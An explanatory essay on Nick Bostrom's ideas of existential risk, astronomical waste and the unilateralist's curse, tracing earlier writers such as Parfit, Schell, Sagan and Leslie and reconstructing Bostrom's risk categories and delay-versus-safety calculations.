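# Nick Bostrom on existential risk, astronomical waste and the unilateralist's curse

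## The three ideas in brief and the thinking before 2001

Existential risk, astronomical waste and the unilateralist's curse are three ideas from the philosophical study of humanity's long-term future. The Swedish-born philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced them between 2001 and 2016, the last with his Oxford colleagues Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg.

An existential risk is a risk that Earth-originating intelligent life will go extinct prematurely, or that some event will permanently and drastically destroy its potential. The difference between an existential risk and a lesser one is like the difference, for a single person, between a fatal car crash and a stolen car, both examples from Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). A permanent brain injury belongs with the crash because, although the victim survives, they can never live the life they had hoped for.

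Astronomical waste is the value lost when delays in advanced technology and space settlement leave the resources of the reachable universe unused. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom argued that this loss is enormous, but that safety should still come before speed because a catastrophe would destroy nearly all of the future's value, while a delay would lose only a tiny fraction. Similarly, someone who inherits a large house has reason to check the wiring before moving in, because losing a few weeks there is better than losing the house to a fire.

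The unilateralist's curse can arise when several people who want what is best for their group can each take a step that affects all of them. If each relies on private judgement, the step will be taken too often, because it takes only one person who overrates it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, give the example of a sports team planning a surprise birthday party for its coach. One player decides it would be more fun to tell the coach in advance and does so, which ruins the surprise whatever the rest of the team thinks.

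Existential risk is a class of disasters, astronomical waste is an argument about how much it matters to prevent them, and the unilateralist's curse concerns who should act when one agent is enough to bring about an outcome. The curse is the most self-contained of the three, because a reader can accept it while rejecting everything Bostrom has written about the far future. It applies to everyday matters such as birthday parties as well as to dangerous viruses. It bears on existential risk when a single laboratory or government could cause a catastrophe for everyone, perhaps while trying to prevent one.

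### Expected value, future people and discounting

The expected value of an action is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all outcomes. A rescue programme that is certain to save 100 people has an expected value of 100 lives. A programme with a 1 per cent chance of saving 20,000 people, and otherwise no effect, has an expected value of 200 lives. Someone who maximises expected value will choose the second programme, even though it fails 99 times in 100. The same arithmetic makes very small changes in the risk of extinction look important. With eight billion people alive, lowering that risk by one in a million is worth 8,000 lives in expectation, even without counting future generations.

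Whether to count them is a question for population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. *Population Ethics*, an online introduction to the field, distinguishes five main approaches, and two of these lead to sharply different conclusions about extinction.

Total utilitarianism is the view that the best outcome has the greatest sum of wellbeing, with future lives counted equally. Suppose ten people each have a wellbeing of 8, for a total of 80. Adding five more people at the same level raises the total to 120, so the larger population is better. The drawback is that a hundred people at level 1 also beat the original ten, by 100 to 80. The British philosopher Derek Parfit scaled this up in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared ten billion people living as well as the luckiest people alive today with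 a vast population whose lives are barely worth living. If there is no limit to the value of extra lives, the vast population is better once it is large enough. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion, and he admitted at the end of the book that he had not found a theory that avoids it and is otherwise acceptable.

On a person-affecting view, by contrast, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. Adding five happy people to the ten is then no improvement, since leaving them out harms nobody. Extinction by war is still terrible because the war kills everyone alive, but the absence of all the people who would have come later does not make it worse.

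Discounting means giving a benefit less weight the later it arrives, usually by a fixed percentage per year. At 3 per cent, £100 a century from now counts for about £5 today. There are good reasons to discount money, because savings earn interest, later generations may be richer, and the payment may never arrive. Applying the same rate to lives merely because they lie in the future is much harder to defend. At 3 per cent a year, one death today would count as much as about 2.6 million deaths in 500 years' time, and at 1 per cent as much as about 145.

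### Writers on extinction before Bostrom

In the 1980s the fear of nuclear war prompted several writers to ask what is bad about extinction beyond the deaths it involves. The American journalist Jonathan Schell tried to isolate the difference in *The Fate of the Earth* (1982) by imagining two catastrophes. In one, a nuclear war kills billions of people but leaves a few million survivors on a habitable planet, who might eventually restore the population. In the other, a substance sterilises everybody but does no other harm, so nobody dies sooner, but the species dies out with the last of the people now living. On a strict person-affecting view, the sterilisation is bad only because of what it does to that last generation, such as the grief of being childless and the hardship of growing old with no one younger to help. Readers who think this leaves out most of what is wrong have to explain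 the rest of the loss in some other way.

Parfit looked to the length of the future to explain why extinction would be especially bad. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Nearly everyone would rank these outcomes from best to worst in that order, but Parfit asked whether the difference between the first and second is bigger than the difference between the second and third. He thought most people would say it is, and the death tolls support that answer. With the world population of the time, roughly five billion, the 99 per cent war would kill 4.95 billion people, and the war that kills everyone would kill 50 million more.

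Parfit believed that the further step was very much worse. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If the whole possible history of civilisation were a day, he wrote, everything so far would take up a fraction of a second. Survivors of the 99 per cent war could still go on to have the rest of that history.

Parfit expected two very different groups to agree. Classical utilitarians would point to the happiness that would never exist. Others see little value in a mere sum of happiness and care instead about science, the arts and progress towards a just world, and they would say that the highest achievements of these kinds lie in future centuries. This breadth matters because he had just conceded that he lacked a satisfactory theory of how to value populations. One can reject total utilitarianism, along with the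 Repugnant Conclusion it implies, and still think extinction far worse than a war with survivors. Holders of person-affecting views are in neither group, though, and the comparison alone gives them no reason to change their minds. Parfit argues against them elsewhere in the book. He points out that our choices easily change who will exist, so a reckless policy may leave a ruined world to people who would never have lived without it. The policy is then worse for none of them, which makes it hard to explain on a person-affecting principle what was wrong with it.

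The astronomer Carl Sagan had already estimated how many future lives human extinction would prevent. New studies suggested that soot and dust from a nuclear war could darken and chill much of the planet, and 40 biologists who assessed them concluded that they could not rule out human extinction. Some commentators replied that this raised the stakes by only a factor of ten or so, from several hundred million deaths to several billion. In *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, Sagan (1983) answered that they had left out the people who would never live. He assumed a constant population, an average lifetime of about 100 years, and a future of ten million years, which he took as typical for a successful species. That gives 100,000 successive lifetimes with about five billion people in each, or some 500 trillion people. By this count, extinction is a million times worse than a war that kills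 hundreds of millions.

Sagan's figure holds only if nothing else ends the species during those ten million years. It also depends heavily on not discounting future lives. Five hundred trillion people over ten million years means about 50 million new lives each year. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, these add up to roughly 1.7 billion lives, well under half of the people alive when Sagan was writing, and the factor of a million disappears. Without discounting, and taking the figure at face value, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million saves 500 million future lives in expectation, compared with 8,000 if only people alive today are counted. Much of the later dispute over astronomical waste is about whether anyone should trust calculations of this kind. Besides the number of lives, Sagan mentioned the loss of culture and science, and of the meaning that our ancestors' lives draw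 from what they contributed to their descendants.

Concern for future generations also entered the debate over nuclear deterrence. People in the West had long debated whether it would be better to be "red or dead", meaning to live under Soviet domination or to die in a nuclear war. McMahan (1986) objected that the slogan was too narrow, and that perhaps its most important omission was the effect of nuclear war on future generations.

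None of this establishes how likely extinction is. John Leslie, a philosopher at the University of Guelph in Canada, took up that question in *The End of the World* (Leslie, 1996), a book that surveys dangers well beyond nuclear weapons and has a chapter on why human history is worth prolonging. In *The end is nigh* (Leslie, 1996), a newspaper article published a month before the book, he listed many of these dangers: engineered diseases, the loss of the ozone layer, runaway greenhouse warming, asteroid impacts, accidents in high-energy physics, self-replicating nanomachines and computers that replace their makers. Going by the dangers alone, he guessed that the risk of extinction within five centuries was about 5 per cent. He then raised the figure to 40 per cent because of the doomsday argument, which he credited to the Cambridge cosmologist Brandon Carter.

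The doomsday argument starts from a person's place in the sequence of all humans who will ever live. Leslie estimates that about one in ten of all humans so far are alive today. If the species dies out soon, being alive now is fairly ordinary. If it lasts for many more centuries or spreads through the galaxy, people alive now will be among the very earliest, perhaps one in 10,000 of all humans or fewer than one in ten million. Evidence favours the hypothesis that makes it less surprising, so being alive now should raise our estimate of the chance of early extinction.

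Applied mechanically, the reasoning gives a far higher risk than Leslie concluded. If the initial chance of early extinction is 5 per cent and the likelihoods compared are one in ten and one in 10,000, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence) raises that chance to about 98 per cent. Leslie must therefore have given the argument much less than its full weight, and how much less was a matter of judgement. His estimates also varied. *Apocalypse sooner or later*, a review of the book in Times Higher Education, quotes him as putting the chance of surviving the five centuries at perhaps 70 per cent, which implies a risk of 30 per cent rather than 40.

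Many readers did not accept the doomsday argument. Mark Greenberg's review in the London Review of Books, *Apocalypse Not Just Now*, treated it as a case study in "probabilistic illusion". In 2002 Bostrom called Leslie's book excellent and cited it repeatedly. He thought the argument might be sound in theory, but that some of the conditions for applying it to our actual situation do not hold. Setting the argument aside leaves Leslie's survey of dangers, which does not depend on it, and his rough estimate of 5 per cent.

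Leslie also disagreed with some philosophers who taught that people who will never exist cannot have a right to be born. That view seemed to imply that the end of all intelligent life would be no tragedy. He called it bad philosophy and listed it among the threats to human survival, "assuming that anyone listened to philosophers".

These writers had no category that covered both extinction and permanent failure. For example, the survivors of Parfit's 99 per cent war might never rebuild because earlier generations had used up the coal, oil and ores that are easy to reach, a possibility Bostrom raises. Humanity would avoid extinction but never reach the scientific and moral achievements Parfit hoped for. A worldwide tyranny stable enough to stop all further progress might have the same result without a war. Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk put such outcomes in the same class as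 extinction. He also had very little research to build on, and complained that scholars had produced more work on the life habits of the dung fly than on existential risks.

### Bostrom and the Future of Humanity Institute

Bostrom took his doctorate at the London School of Economics in 2000. In April 2001, while still in his twenties, he presented an early version of the existential risk paper at a gathering in Palo Alto of the Foresight Institute, an organisation concerned with nanotechnology. In 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, with initial funding from the donor James Martin. According to Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, the institute had three salaried researchers besides its director in the early years and about 40 staff at its peak, shortly before the Covid-19 pandemic. Bostrom's best-known book, *Superintelligence* (2014), began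 there as a chapter on artificial intelligence in a planned book about existential risk.

The papers on existential risk and astronomical waste came before the Future of Humanity Institute, according to the institute's own list of publications. Only the work on the unilateralist's curse was done while it existed. Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, still credits the institute with bringing the world the concept of existential risk. Sandberg, who worked there, says more carefully that others had thought about human extinction before, and that the institute pioneered its systematic study.

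The Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024 after a long conflict with the university's Faculty of Philosophy. According to its closing statement (Future of Humanity Institute, 2024), the faculty froze the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. Sandberg, giving one side's account, blames slow and rigid administration.

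## The 2002 paper that defined existential risk

Bostrom was at Yale when the Journal of Evolution and Technology published *Existential Risks* in March 2002. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, trace the field of existential risk studies back to this paper. Most earlier writers had studied one danger at a time, whereas Bostrom treated the dangers as a single class.

### The definition and the meaning of "risk"

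Bostrom describes the size of a risk along three dimensions. Scope is how many people are at risk, intensity is how badly each would suffer, and probability is the best current estimate that the harm will happen. Scope and intensity form a six-cell grid.

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Theft of a car | Fatal car crash |
| Local | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

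A terminal risk either kills its victims or harms them so badly that they can never live the sort of life they aspire to. Examples include a life sentence in prison for one person and permanent enslavement for a whole people. Existential risks are both global and terminal. Bostrom defines an existential risk as one where an adverse outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

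The word "permanently" excludes disasters from which humanity could recover. Bostrom therefore classes a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade as endurable, though both would be horrific. A nuclear war between India and Pakistan might be terminal for the cities it hit but endurable for the species. Bostrom wrote that the world wars and the Black Death, though tragic for the people they struck, were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". In his view, they had not greatly changed the total of human happiness and suffering or determined the fate of the species.

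Bostrom means subjective probability, which is how strongly someone should expect an outcome given what they know. If you toss a coin and cover it with your hand, you should still put the chance of heads at 50 per cent, even though the coin has already landed. Bostrom's example is the first test of an atomic bomb. Some physicists had feared that the heat of the explosion would fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air, releasing enough energy to set fire to the whole atmosphere. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* recounts how Emil Konopinski and colleagues concluded that it was unreasonable to expect such a chain reaction. It also discusses a risk of three in a million, a figure associated with the physicist Arthur Compton.

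We now know that the bomb could not have ignited the atmosphere. Bostrom nevertheless counts the test as the first existential risk that humans created, because the people deciding whether to go ahead could not completely rule out a disaster. On this definition, learning more physics can remove an existential risk without changing anything in the world. Well-informed people can also disagree widely about how large a risk is. President Kennedy is said to have put the chance of a nuclear war with the Soviet Union at between one in three and even. The mathematician John von Neumann, who helped shape early American nuclear strategy, was reportedly certain that such a war would happen and kill everyone.

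### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom sorted existential risks into four categories, which he replaced with new ones in 2013. Three of the original four refer to posthumanity, by which he meant a society in which technology has given people far greater physical and mental powers and much longer lives.

A bang is a relatively sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate, that wipes out intelligent life. Bostrom ranked the bangs roughly by probability and put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first. He imagined someone releasing robots the size of bacteria that copy themselves, feed on organic matter and eat up the biosphere. Another bang is an engineered virus that spreads unnoticed for a long time before killing most of the people it infects. Bostrom cited a recent case as a warning. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice accidentally produced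 a form of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones, and they soon published the work in the open literature.

Bostrom ranked a badly programmed superintelligence fourth on his list, behind threats including nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in. He offered the order as a starting point for discussion, and the field's priorities have since changed. Beard, Rowe and Fox write in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (2020) that many scholars of existential risk consider artificial intelligence the most significant threat.

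In a crunch, human life continues but never reaches posthumanity. For example, a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement might take over the world and use advanced surveillance or mind control to prevent revolt and permanently stop technological progress. In another crunch, which Bostrom calls technological arrest, the transition to posthumanity proves too difficult. He would count this as an existential disaster even if people lived comfortably for millions of years. Readers who see nothing especially valuable about becoming posthuman will disagree, although they can still accept everything he writes about bangs. His list of crunches also includes "dysgenic" pressures, the possibility that evolution might favour fertility over intellect. He thought natural selection was far too slow for this to matter, but the passage later drew political criticism.

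In a shriek, humanity becomes posthuman, but in a form that realises only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable. One of Bostrom's shrieks begins with an upload, a human mind transferred to a computer. The upload makes itself more intelligent, uses that intelligence to design further improvements, and soon becomes far more capable than everyone else. If it then prevents others from uploading, the whole future may reflect the preferences of one selfish individual. In another shriek, a small group controls the first superintelligence and uses it to permanently impose mistaken religious or ethical convictions on the world.

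Identifying a shriek requires deciding what is desirable, since the founders of that regime might regard it as a complete success. Bostrom thinks his examples would count as shrieks on most reasonable views, but he also gives a much less clear case. Many people alive today would like to live long enough to become posthuman. If a desirable future has to include them, even a smooth and peaceful transition 80 years from now would be an existential catastrophe, because nearly all of them would already be dead. He adds in a footnote that, on this view, the 150,000 deaths around the world every day are part of a disaster that may already be under way. He calls this a profound problem about value and leaves it unresolved.

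### The evolutionary whimper and the singleton

In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses almost everything we value. It might slowly fall to hostile aliens with better technology. Bostrom leaves that danger to future generations because we can do nothing about it now. He takes evolution more seriously, and in an appendix he sets out eleven steps by which it might lead to a whimper.

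Human evolution is slow, Bostrom argues, because each generation takes at least fifteen years or so, whereas uploads and artificial minds could copy themselves almost instantly. Some of these minds would devote part of their resources to what he calls hobbies, activities that we may value but that bring little or no economic return. Others would put everything into growth. If both types started with equal resources, and the hobbyists grew by 9 per cent in each round while their rivals grew by 10 per cent, the hobbyists would own only about 1 per cent of the total after 500 rounds.

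With secure property rights, the hobbyists could at least keep what they had. The rest of the universe would still go to minds that might not be conscious and whose activities we might find worthless. But property rights would be hard to enforce over cosmic distances, and without them the more efficient minds could drive the hobbyists to extinction. A society could prevent this by taxing the others to support the hobbyists, but it would then grow more slowly than societies that did not, and eventually lose out to them. Bostrom concludes that the only way to avoid a whimper may be a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This could be a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence, and many different groups and individuals could live under it.

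Bostrom says this is a suggestive story, not a rigorous proof. It holds only if the things we value will be a handicap in future competition, and they might not be. He notes that play presumably evolved because it was useful, and curiosity or friendship might be useful to posthuman minds too, though he is right that nothing guarantees it. A singleton could end the competition that threatens our values, but this remedy is also dangerous. Bostrom himself lists a stable world government as a possible cause of both crunches and shrieks, and a singleton would have no rival to correct its mistakes.

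### Where the 25 per cent figure comes from

Bostrom describes two ways to estimate the chance of reaching posthumanity. The direct way is to give each disaster a probability, add the probabilities and subtract the total from one. This works only if no two of the disasters can both happen. For example, two independent disasters with a 20 per cent chance each leave a 64 per cent chance of escaping both, but this method gives 60 per cent. The bigger difficulty is finding the probabilities. Bostrom ranks his scenarios but gives none of them a probability, so he never does the calculation.

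The indirect way relies on general features of the world rather than guesses about particular technologies. One is the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of extraterrestrial life when it could have arisen on so many planets. At least one step between a lifeless planet and a civilisation that spreads visibly through space must be extremely improbable. The economist Robin Hanson named this step the Great Filter. If it lies behind us, perhaps at the origin of life or of complex cells, we have already been lucky. If it lies ahead, almost every civilisation like ours may destroy itself. Finding traces of independent life on another planet would be bad news because it would suggest that the early steps are easy. Without such a discovery, Bostrom thinks, we can learn little about our chances from the Great Filter.

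He also warns against taking too much comfort from our survival so far. Suppose life arises on 1,000 planets, and natural disasters wipe it out on 999 of them before intelligent beings evolve. The inhabitants of the remaining planet will see an unbroken history of survival, just as they would if such disasters were rare. This is an observation selection effect, a bias in the evidence that exists because only survivors are around to examine it.

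He gave more weight to his own simulation argument. If advanced civilisations ran many detailed simulations of their ancestors, simulated people would vastly outnumber original ones, so we would probably be simulated ourselves. Anyone confident that we are not simulated must therefore believe either that we will almost certainly never reach the posthuman stage, or that almost no posthuman civilisation runs many such simulations. The argument does not determine how we should divide our belief between these options, and only the first means we are likely to fail.

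Bostrom's last consideration is psychological. Films and novels may shape our sense of which futures are realistic, and a sudden extinction with no heroes or survivors makes a poor plot. He hypothesized a resulting "good-story bias" that would lead people to overestimate the likelihood of robot armies that humans defeat, and to underestimate that of dull, abrupt endings. The research on whether people misjudge everyday risks was mixed, and he cautioned that even firm results might not carry over to existential risks.

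In Bostrom's opinion, setting the probability of existential disaster "lower than 25% would be misguided", and the best estimate might be considerably higher. Beard and colleagues interpret the figure as a starting estimate derived from abstract arguments, which Bostrom then adjusted for what he called the balance of evidence. They informally give such arguments the lowest possible rating for rigour, and individual opinions a rating between low and medium. Bostrom had set aside the doomsday argument and found little guidance in the Great Filter, so the figure must rest mostly on the simulation argument and his own judgement of the technological dangers.

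He also gave no time limit, which makes the figure hard to compare with others. A constant risk of 1 per cent per century would add up to 25 per cent in about 2,900 years. Later estimates usually specify a period. In *Existential Risk* (2013), Bostrom wrote that estimates of a 10 to 20 per cent total risk this century were fairly typical among people who had studied the question, and that they relied heavily on subjective judgement. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2023) reported on a tournament that the institute held in 2022. Forecasters with a record of accurate short-range predictions put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1 per cent, and experts in relevant fields put it at 6 per cent. Those numbers leave out crunches, shrieks and whimpers that humans survive. Bostrom thought that even a 1 per cent risk of existential disaster would deserve very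 serious attention, so his case for studying the subject does not depend on the higher figure.

### Why ordinary ways of managing risk fail

Societies usually learn to manage dangers through trial and error, but Bostrom argues that this cannot work for existential risks because nobody would get a second try. We have to foresee new threats and pay to prevent them before they do any harm. Small meteor impacts help astronomers estimate how often large ones occur, but most of the serious existential risks have no milder version to learn from. Our fears and institutions are unreliable guides to these risks because both developed in response to disasters that people survived.

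Incentives are also a problem, because reducing existential risk is a global public good. Everyone benefits from it, including those who contribute nothing. Suppose a safety programme costs £1 billion and brings the world £10 billion in benefits. A country with 4 per cent of the world's population might receive £400 million of this, so it would lose money by paying for the programme alone. If every country reasons the same way, nobody will fund it. Most of the people who would benefit have not been born yet and cannot contribute.

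### Treaties and pre-emptive force

Bostrom first recommends more research and greater public awareness, then an international system for sharing the costs of safety fairly. Many of the dangers cross borders, so laws in most countries achieve little if a few others develop a destructive technology anyway. Paying every reluctant government to sign a treaty may not work either, because each can hold out for a better offer.

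He therefore argued that a powerful state or coalition should be ready, as a last resort, to act without general consent and to use force pre-emptively. His hypothetical case begins with a laboratory that has built an assembler, a machine that can make a wide range of objects atom by atom. Experts can foresee that dangerous self-copying robots will be much easier to make than any reliable defence, and designs for the robots may already be on the internet. Most of the research is public, so other laboratories will soon have assemblers too. Sooner or later a hostile state, a hate group or a lone individual will release the robots and destroy the biosphere. Bostrom says the only option in this case is to keep the technology from spreading until defences are in place.

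He would start with an agreement that lets states have assemblers but requires them to accept temporary limits on their use and thorough monitoring. The coalition would put pressure on any state that refused to join, and would threaten or use force only if all persuasion failed. Bostrom argues that in such an extreme case, preventing the destruction of humankind overrides the usual moral prohibition on violating a country's sovereignty. He would treat a decision to develop the technology without adequate regulation as an act of aggression, even if the country had attacked nobody, because it would endanger the rest of the world more than firing several nuclear missiles in random directions.

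Bostrom adds that the intervention should go no further than necessary to reduce the threat to an acceptable level. He says it might be right to compensate the people of the offending country, many of whom would bear little or no responsibility for their leaders' actions. He hopes the situation never arises but wants people to think about it in advance, because democracies struggle to act without public support and the first visible demonstration of the danger might end the world.

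The argument is persuasive largely because Bostrom stipulates that disaster is almost certain and persuasion has failed, and takes for granted that an intervention could be decisive. A real government could only estimate all this subjectively and might be wrong about any of it. The later work on the unilateralist's curse gives a reason to expect that well-meaning states would use force too often. Bostrom did not consider that problem in 2002, although elsewhere in the paper he recommended a gradual shift from unilateral national strength towards an international security system that could prevent arms races.

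### Choosing the order in which technologies arrive

Bostrom doubted that anyone could permanently block a feasible technology with large commercial potential. Governments and funders can still influence how quickly different technologies develop, and sometimes which comes first. He proposed differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. In biology, for example, vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors should be developed before new weapons.

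People can't always tell in advance which side a technology belongs on. The scientists who created the lethal mousepox virus were working on pest control. Bostrom wanted to promote surveillance because it would make regulations easier to enforce, but surveillance also keeps the world government in power in one of his crunches. He acknowledged that dictators could misuse it and argued that citizens should be able to monitor the surveillance agencies.

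He also wanted superintelligence to arrive early. He reasoned that we would have to face its dangers eventually, and that once we had it, it could advise on policy and help develop defences against nanotechnology faster. Having nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. Suppose that each technology carries a 10 per cent risk of existential catastrophe, but a superintelligence would cut the risk from nanotechnology to 2 per cent. The chance of surviving both is then about 88 per cent if superintelligence comes first, and 81 per cent if it comes second.

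This calculation assumes that superintelligence is equally dangerous whenever it arrives. If researchers could use the extra time to reduce its risk from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, the chance of survival with nanotechnology first would rise to about 89 per cent, and waiting would be slightly better. The case for an early superintelligence therefore depends on how much a delay would reduce that risk, which Bostrom did not estimate.

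Some of his other proposals were cheap and uncontroversial. He suggested more money for tracking asteroids and an independent watchdog to commission reviews of potentially dangerous physics experiments. He also called for better monitoring of epidemics and larger stocks of medicines, which would probably be worth the cost even if extinction were not a concern.

Bostrom ended the paper with the first statement of maxipok, the rule of thumb that we should maximise the probability of an "okay outcome", any outcome that avoids existential disaster. He thought this aim should dominate when people act out of concern for humankind as a whole, because so much is at stake. He did not regard the rule as absolute, since there are clearly other moral objectives besides preventing a global disaster.

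## Astronomical waste: the 2003 argument for safety over speed

The case for maxipok depends on how much humanity could lose. Bostrom (2003) estimated that loss in *Astronomical Waste*, a short article in the journal Utilitas. He began with the resources that go to waste even if nothing goes wrong. Stars shine on empty space, and energy that could have supported people is lost into black holes. The longer humanity takes to settle other star systems, the more of these resources it will never use.

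The first half of the article looks like a case for developing technology as fast as possible. The second half argues that total utilitarians should care far more about safety. The argument has seven steps:

1. The best outcome has the greatest sum of wellbeing, and it makes no difference where or when people live.
2. A technologically advanced civilisation could use the resources of the reachable universe to support an enormous number of worthwhile lives.
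3. While nobody uses those resources, some of them disappear for good.
4. Every year of delay therefore has an enormous cost.
5. An existential catastrophe would cost far more, because it would remove nearly all the value of a future lasting billions of years, while the delays we can influence last only years or decades.
6. Some of our actions change the probability of existential catastrophe by more than the tiny fraction of value that such a delay would cost.
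7. Total utilitarians should therefore put reducing existential risk ahead of speeding up technology.

Bostrom also concludes that standard utilitarians should focus all their efforts on existential risk. That doesn't follow from the seven steps, because utilitarians can do other things besides hastening or delaying technology, such as treating malaria or trying to make a surviving civilisation better. In the argument, the number of future lives is a reason to put safety above treating malaria. It isn't a reason to put safety above improving a surviving civilisation, which could affect just as many people.

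### Counting the lives

The astronomer Milan Ćirković had earlier estimated the loss at 10⁴⁶ or more potential lives for every century of delay. His estimate assumed that a civilisation could put all the lost resources to productive use, which Bostrom thought too generous. Bostrom based his own estimate on the computing power that stars could supply.

The Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes our own, contains roughly 10¹³ stars. With advanced nanotechnology, a civilisation might build enough computers around each star to carry out 10⁴² operations a second, or 10⁵⁵ for the whole supercluster. Simulating a human brain might take 10¹⁷ operations a second, so these computers could run 10³⁸ minds at the same time.

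If each life lasts a century, the supercluster could support 10³⁸ lives per century. A century has about 3.2 billion seconds, so each second of delay means about 3 × 10²⁸ fewer lives, which Bostrom rounds up to 10²⁹.

He repeats the calculation for people with ordinary biological bodies. Ten billion people around each of 10¹³ stars makes 10²³ people. Spread over a century, that is about 30 trillion lives for every second of delay, more than the ten trillion he claims.

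The most speculative input is the computing power of a star, which comes from an unpublished manuscript by Robert Bradbury about "Matrioshka brains", computers powered by stars. The figure for the brain is a rough upper estimate, and a lower one would make the total larger. The calculation also assumes that simulated brains have experiences that matter morally, and if they don't, the 10³⁸ simulated minds might have no value.

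The biological version avoids these problems, but it puts more people around an average star than live on Earth today, and most of them would presumably need artificial habitats. Both versions also describe a supercluster that is already full. The philosopher Toby Ord (2021) writes in *The Edges of Our Universe* that the nearest large cluster of galaxies is 50 million light years away, so even a ship travelling at almost the speed of light would take 50 million years to get there.

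Bostrom says that the exact numbers don't matter as long as they are huge. Comparing safety with speed doesn't even require huge numbers, because the losses from delay and from catastrophe are both proportional to the number of lives the future could hold. Making that number a thousand times smaller leaves the ranking unchanged. The number does matter when the alternative is to help people alive now. The argument then depends on multiplying enormous values by very small probabilities, which many philosophers distrust.

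The argument also requires that future lives be worth living. Bostrom calls this a weak assumption, since most people think that present lives are typically worthwhile, and a civilisation able to settle a supercluster could presumably provide at least the minimum conditions for a good life. Markus Bredberg (2023), in *A counterargument to the argument of astronomical waste*, replies that technology tends to advance faster than the wisdom needed to use it, so we can't assume that future lives will be good. Bredberg claims only that their quality is very hard to predict, not that it will be bad. That uncertainty would defeat the case for survival only if the bad possibilities were weighty enough to cancel the good ones. But Bredberg is right that a civilisation able to provide good lives might not do so.

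### Why safety outweighs speed

Bostrom says cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. He doesn't show the calculation, but it is easy to reconstruct. Let *p* be the probability that humanity avoids catastrophe and settles space, *T* the number of years the resources will last, and *N* the value produced in each of those years. The expected value of the future is then *pNT*.

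Now suppose a safety measure raises the probability by one percentage point but delays settlement by *d* years. The expected value becomes (*p* + 0.01)*N*(*T* − *d*). The two expected values are equal when

*d* = 0.01*T* / (*p* + 0.01).

*N* no longer appears, so the number of lives makes no difference here. Galaxies last for billions of years, so *T* can be set at one billion years. If the chance of success starts at 50 per cent, the measure is worth a delay of up to 19.6 million years. If it starts at 99 per cent, the limit is 10 million years, the lowest possible for this *T* because the probability can't rise above 100 per cent. A longer-lasting future would raise the limit.

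Bostrom adds, with slight exaggeration, that even the smallest effect on the probability of settlement outweighs any effect on its timing. If the future lasts one billion years, a ten-year delay loses one part in 100 million of it, so the reduction in existential risk needed to justify that delay is at most one in 100 million. Almost any serious safety measure would be meant to reduce the risk by much more.

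However, the calculation assumes that waiting is safe. Ćirković's *Forecast for the Next Eon* points out that civilisations that don't settle space are more exposed to existential risks, so postponing settlement may also make it less likely to happen at all. Even a small risk matters. The *Astronomical waste* entry on the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki uses an illustrative risk of 0.1 per cent per decade. If that risk lasts until settlement, a ten-year delay has to reduce other risks by at least 0.1 per cent to break even. This is 100,000 times the reduction needed to make up for the wasted resources alone.

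Putting safety first can therefore sometimes mean going faster. Faster progress in deflecting asteroids, for instance, could make humanity safer. But the wiki entry argues that new technologies are responsible for most existential risk, and that faster development will matter much more for how it changes this risk than for how much sooner it gets us into space. In 2002 Bostrom had wanted superintelligence to arrive early because he thought it would help with other dangers.

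The case for speed itself also has a gap, because faster progress could bring humanity's end forward. Ord identifies this gap in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay published by the research organisation Forethought. Suppose humanity has five more centuries, worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 units of value, for a total of 15. A burst of progress lets it skip the first century and go straight to the second. If an outside event such as the death of the Sun fixes the end date, humanity gets an extra century at the end, worth at least 5, and the total rises to at least 19. If humanity ends because of a technology it eventually invents, the burst also brings that invention forward by a century, and the total falls to 14.

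Bostrom's claim that earlier settlement adds lives assumes an end date of the first kind. Ord doesn't say which kind is more likely. If humanity is likely to destroy itself, speeding up everything equally could make the future worse, but the case for preventing that destruction would remain.

### What a year of delay costs

Later writers have estimated more carefully how much each year of delay would waste. The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2013), in *Astronomical waste*, argued that because the universe has existed for at least 10 billion years, it would be a remarkable coincidence if its resources were now disappearing much faster than one part in 10 billion a year.

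Ord calculated how fast galaxies are moving permanently out of reach. Because the expansion of the universe is speeding up, a signal sent today at the speed of light could only ever reach galaxies that are now within 16.5 billion light years. This radius shrinks by about one light year every year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the proportion lost each year is about three times 1 in 16.5 billion, or 1 in 5.5 billion, which Ord rounds to 1 in 5 billion. That is about three galaxies a year out of 20 billion.

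The table compares these estimates with a simple version of Bostrom's. The last column assumes that humanity would otherwise be almost certain to succeed, which gives the shortest delay in each case.

| Basis of the estimate | Proportion lost each year | Delay worth one percentage point of risk |
|---|---|---|
| Resources that last one billion years | 1 in 1 billion | 10 million years |
| Age of the universe | 1 in 10 billion | 100 million years |
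| Galaxies moving out of reach | 1 in 5 billion | 50 million years |

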